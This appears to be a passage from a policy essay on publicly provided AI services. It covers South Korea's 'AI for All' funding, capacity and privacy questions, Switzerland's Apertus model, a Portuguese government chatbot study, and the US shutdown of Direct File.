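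Han (2026) reported in *Can AI be a public utility?* that the government requires at least half of the AI use to go to qualifying Korean models and at least another 30 percent to models from other Korean companies. That leaves at most a fifth for foreign models. An official told 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]* that the companies could use foreign models only where Korean ones fall short, such as in difficult reasoning. The basic functions must be free and unlimited, but companies may add advertising or charge for specialized features.

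For 2026 the government supplied 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips and no operating money. It has planned to spend 250 billion won a year from 2027 to 2030, according to a ministry document reported by mt.co.kr's *[Exclusive] 'AI for All'* (2026). In 2027, about 170 billion won will rent roughly 2,000 chips, 30 billion will go directly to the three groups, and 50 billion will connect specialized services, such as booking tools, to their platforms, according to Han and Shin (2026), in *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*. Parliament approved the 2027 budget on December 2 and kept the ministry's total for AI at 9.4 trillion won, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*.

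Under Sitaraman and Parek's definition, AI for All is outsourced provision because private companies run it. It still works like a public option for users, since anyone may use it and the government guarantees that it is free. It also gives the government several suppliers already operating, which was the Pentagon's main advantage when it replaced Claude. From March 2027, officials may reassign chips based on how much people use each service. They have also considered replacing a company that attracts very few users.

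Rewarding companies for use favors a chatbot that needs five answers to settle a tax question over one that settles it in a single answer. If officials instead based rewards on completed applications or correct answers, the companies would have more reason to solve problems quickly.

### Doubts about capacity

The promise of unlimited use raises the question of whether the service will have enough computing power. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, made an estimate from Nvidia's test results. One B200 chip can produce about 10,000 tokens a second with a model of 70 billion parameters. Nam assumed that each person asks four questions a day, that an answer averages 500 tokens, and that demand at the busiest time is six times the average. The number of people whom one chip can serve in a day is then

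10,000 × 86,400 ÷ (6 × 4 × 500) = 72,000

At that rate, the 256 chips that the government first planned to give each of two operators could serve 18.4 million people a day.

The ministry's estimate is much more cautious. An official said that about 2,000 chips could serve 10 million people a day, or 5,000 per chip. That is about 14 times as much computing per person as Nam's estimate allows. The service may need the extra computing because SK Telecom's A.X K1 model has about 500 billion parameters, seven times as many as the model in Nam's calculation. Filling in forms or booking tickets also uses far more tokens than giving a short answer.

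### A rough cost per user

The published figures give a rough cost per person if the full 250 billion won is spent in 2027.

| Assumed number of users | Won per user a year | Dollars per user a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million a day, the capacity officials expect | 25,000 | $18 |
| 15 million a month, the three groups' combined goal | 16,700 | $12 |
| 3 million a month, a fifth of that goal | 83,300 | $60 |

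The goal of 15 million comes from Financial News' *AI for All to Launch This Year* (2026). Ten million daily users would mean more than ten million monthly ones, so the first row overstates the cost per person who uses the service at all. The table leaves out the companies' own investment and the much larger sums the government spends on developing Korean models. The table also keeps spending the same for any number of users, though the government could rent fewer chips if demand were low.

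The rental budget is at least consistent with the plan. Renting one B200 costs 6.6 million won a month, according to mt.co.kr, so 170 billion won would pay for about 2,100 chips for a year. But no budget can guarantee unlimited use. If a few heavy users ran software agents all day, the companies would have to slow the service down or ask for more money.

The service would cost $12 to $18 a year, far less than a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription. But most Koreans who use AI rely on free versions of foreign services, so the subscription is a poor comparison for them. The public would gain protection in case those free versions became worse or disappeared, along with easier access to government services.

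People will use AI for All only if it is good enough. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet that it was almost 90 percent as good as some foreign companies' paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). But in August tests, four teams competing to build a national model averaged 22.5 out of 40 points on benchmarks, and none scored above 30, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. These scores can't be converted into a percentage of ChatGPT's quality, and the models may have improved since. A published comparison on questions that residents ask would be more useful than either figure.

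### Switzerland's open model

Switzerland has built a public AI model but does not guarantee a service. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed the model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 and have since updated it to version 1.5. Outsiders can examine its weights, training data and code, so it has much of the openness that Schneier and Sanders want. The first version was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, about 40 percent of it non-English.

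The Swiss telecommunications company Swisscom offers Apertus to businesses. A nonprofit, the Public AI Inference Utility, lets the public use it online. The nonprofit runs Apertus on computers from partners, including national computing centers and commercial clouds such as Amazon's. If a cloud company withdrew, the nonprofit would have to find other machines or serve fewer people. It has no legal duty to keep the service running.

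Apertus itself would remain available, because anyone may run it. South Korea's government pays for an AI service but depends on companies for most of the models. A country could combine the two approaches by running a model like Apertus on public machines and guaranteeing everyone access, though the model would be weaker than the best private ones. The first Apertus roughly matched Llama 3, which Meta had released the year before.

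### Portugal's official chatbot and a local rival

A smaller public service may not need the best model. The Portuguese government's website has a chatbot that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services and runs on a large technology company's system. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* reports experiments with a rival that University of Lisbon researchers built in partnership with the government agency responsible for the official chatbot. They used an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters that they had further trained in Portuguese. Their system searched the website and gave the model up to three relevant pages before it answered.

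The researchers tested both systems on 146 short questions and on longer versions that added background, as a real person might. Another AI model compared each answer with a reference answer and scored the similarity from 0 to 5.

| System | Short questions | Longer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Official chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Local model with 70 billion parameters, using the website's pages | 4.14 | 3.97 |
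| The same local model without the pages | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Local model with 8 billion parameters, using the pages | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The two best systems are probably too close to separate with so few questions. The researchers built their own model from the one that served as judge, so the judge may have favored answers phrased like its own. Human judges who did not know which system wrote each answer would have been fairer. The larger differences in the table are more reliable. Using the government's own pages helped a great deal, and the small model was much worse even with them.

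The researchers' system gave no useful answer to about 6 percent of relevant questions because it misclassified them as unrelated to public services. A resident would at least know that the chatbot had not helped and could ask someone else.

The local system ran on ten Nvidia L40 chips but was slow when many people used it. With 100 people asking at once, half of the answers took more than 23 seconds to reach 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. With 500 people, half took more than a minute.

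The researchers called such services affordable but gave no cost in money. At an illustrative price of $1 per chip per hour, ten chips would cost roughly $88,000 a year. If an answer averages 300 tokens, the chips could answer about 125,000 questions a day running constantly at the speed measured with 100 people, or about 21,000 if peak demand is six times the average. At the lower volume, each question would cost a little over one cent, not including staff. Most people would wait about a minute for a full answer at busy times, and shortening that wait would require more chips or faster software.

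### Whether public AI can keep up

Lockwood thought in 2024 that government could not match the AI industry's spending or hire enough of its experts. He called it "patently absurd" to expect large numbers of affordable, mission-driven AI staff, because they could earn more elsewhere. He also doubted that higher pay would be enough without a clear mission and a workplace that supported its best people.

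The 2026 results support his view of the most advanced models. South Korea had a multitrillion-won program and established companies, yet its best models were still behind foreign ones. The price cuts of 2026 also support his view that AI companies compete fiercely.

His objection matters less for ordinary services. Portugal's researchers did not have to train a model from scratch, and the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only a few months. A public body could rely on such releases for years. But it would need its own developers if companies stopped publishing their models, which is a reason to continue projects like Apertus.

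Lockwood also could not picture a successful company withholding an important service because of a dispute with a president. When agencies and other customers lost access to Claude models in 2026, the orders came from the government, not from Anthropic. This partly supports Lockwood, but it also means that a public service could be cut off by the same kind of political decision.

### Government as an operator

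Governments have often run technology badly. HealthCare.gov, the US health insurance website, barely worked when it opened in October 2013, and the fraud accusations in Michigan and Australia did far more harm. Lockwood asked for examples of functions that government runs well itself. The hurricane center, which has a long record of improving its forecasts, is one.

Governments can also guarantee a service without operating it. Lockwood's preferred model is the US national laboratories, where contractors run government-owned facilities and technology companies supply the supercomputers. A city could own its AI system and hire a company to maintain it. The city would still need staff who could judge the company's work, but that is a smaller task than building the system.

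A successful public service could also harm private ones. 고병철, a computer scientist at Keimyung University in South Korea, told 김 that government chatbots could take customers from Korean AI companies. He wants the government to buy commercial services instead, so that young companies can build a sales record to show other customers. But public bodies would then depend on those companies, and he did not explain how to prevent this.

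As a compromise, government could provide a minimum service and let companies sell anything better. AI for All partly follows this approach by letting participating companies charge for specialized features. This gives the companies a reason to keep the free version limited, so the government would have to watch for that.

### Watching and steering citizens

A state-run assistant could reveal more about people than an ordinary government website does, because they might ask it about debt, pregnancy or a protest, and it might keep a record. South Korea's service will detect users' locations to offer relevant help. President Lee Jae-myung has also suggested paying people a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI. 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) reported that the government was considering both the dividend and vouchers.

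Officials reply that the three companies will store the data and be responsible for any leak. The companies may use it to improve their services only with consent or after removing personal details. Lee also argued that a domestic service protects the country's data, citing a breach involving Anthropic's Mythos model. Private chatbots collect the same kinds of information, but a company can't use it to stop a person's benefits. If a government can order the companies to hand over their records, storing the data outside government offers limited protection.

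On November 26, shortly before the opening, the head of the agency managing the project said it was still discussing privacy, security and limits on the AI's behavior with the companies for features planned for 2027, such as booking train tickets and telling people about benefits (최, 2026, *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*). South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires risk management for AI in public services. But Henry Haggard concludes in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026) that the country has not yet built the capacity to evaluate how these systems affect public services.

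Steering a chatbot's answers would be harder to notice than a leak. A government could instruct its chatbot to describe a new tax favorably or leave out an opposition party's objections, and the chatbot would not have to say anything false. Having three companies run the service gives people some protection, though all three depend on the same ministry for chips. Universities could ask each service the same few hundred political questions every month and publish the answers. People could then see any sudden change just before an election and compare the answers with those of foreign chatbots.

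Schneier and Sanders argue for openness in AI. With a model like Apertus, researchers can examine the data and run their own copy, so they could detect a change in the model itself. They would also need to see the operator's instructions and the pages the model can search, because even an unaltered model can give a slanted answer if someone controls what it reads.

### The end of Direct File

Even a public option that people like can disappear after an election. In 2024 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) introduced Direct File, a free website where people with fairly simple finances could file their income taxes. Before that, most people who filed online used commercial software. In 2002 the IRS had promised not to offer its own filing software, and in return companies agreed to give many taxpayers a free version of theirs. A government audit later found that more than 14 million people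 had paid to file in one year although they qualified to file for free. The IRS dropped its promise in 2019.

In its first year, Direct File was available in 12 states and about 141,000 people used it. Ninety percent of those surveyed rated it excellent or above average. The next year it reached 25 states and almost 297,000 users. The Trump administration then ended it, and the IRS told states in November 2025 that it would not be available in 2026. Congress had already funded a study of replacing it with a public-private partnership.

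The administration pointed to Direct File's low use and high costs. The program cost about $41 million in 2025, or $138 for each return. But most of the money went on building a system that could have served many more people. If three million people had used it on the same budget, it would have cost about $14 each. Measured by cost per user, a new public service therefore looks worst in its first years, when it is also easiest to close.

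Direct File also had few people to defend it. Only about 0.2 percent of American taxpayers used it, and the IRS did not offer it in half of the states. Social Security has survived much stronger opposition partly because tens of millions of people receive its payments. South Korea plans to open its service to everyone at once, which could give the service a similar advantage if many people use it.

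Publishing a service's software can protect only part of it. The IRS released most of Direct File's code in 2025, so another government could adapt it. But someone still has to run the website, answer users' questions and update the software each year for changes in tax law. A law could make such a service harder to close by requiring a legislative vote and a working replacement first. South Korea's funding plan runs through 2030, when President Lee's single term ends.
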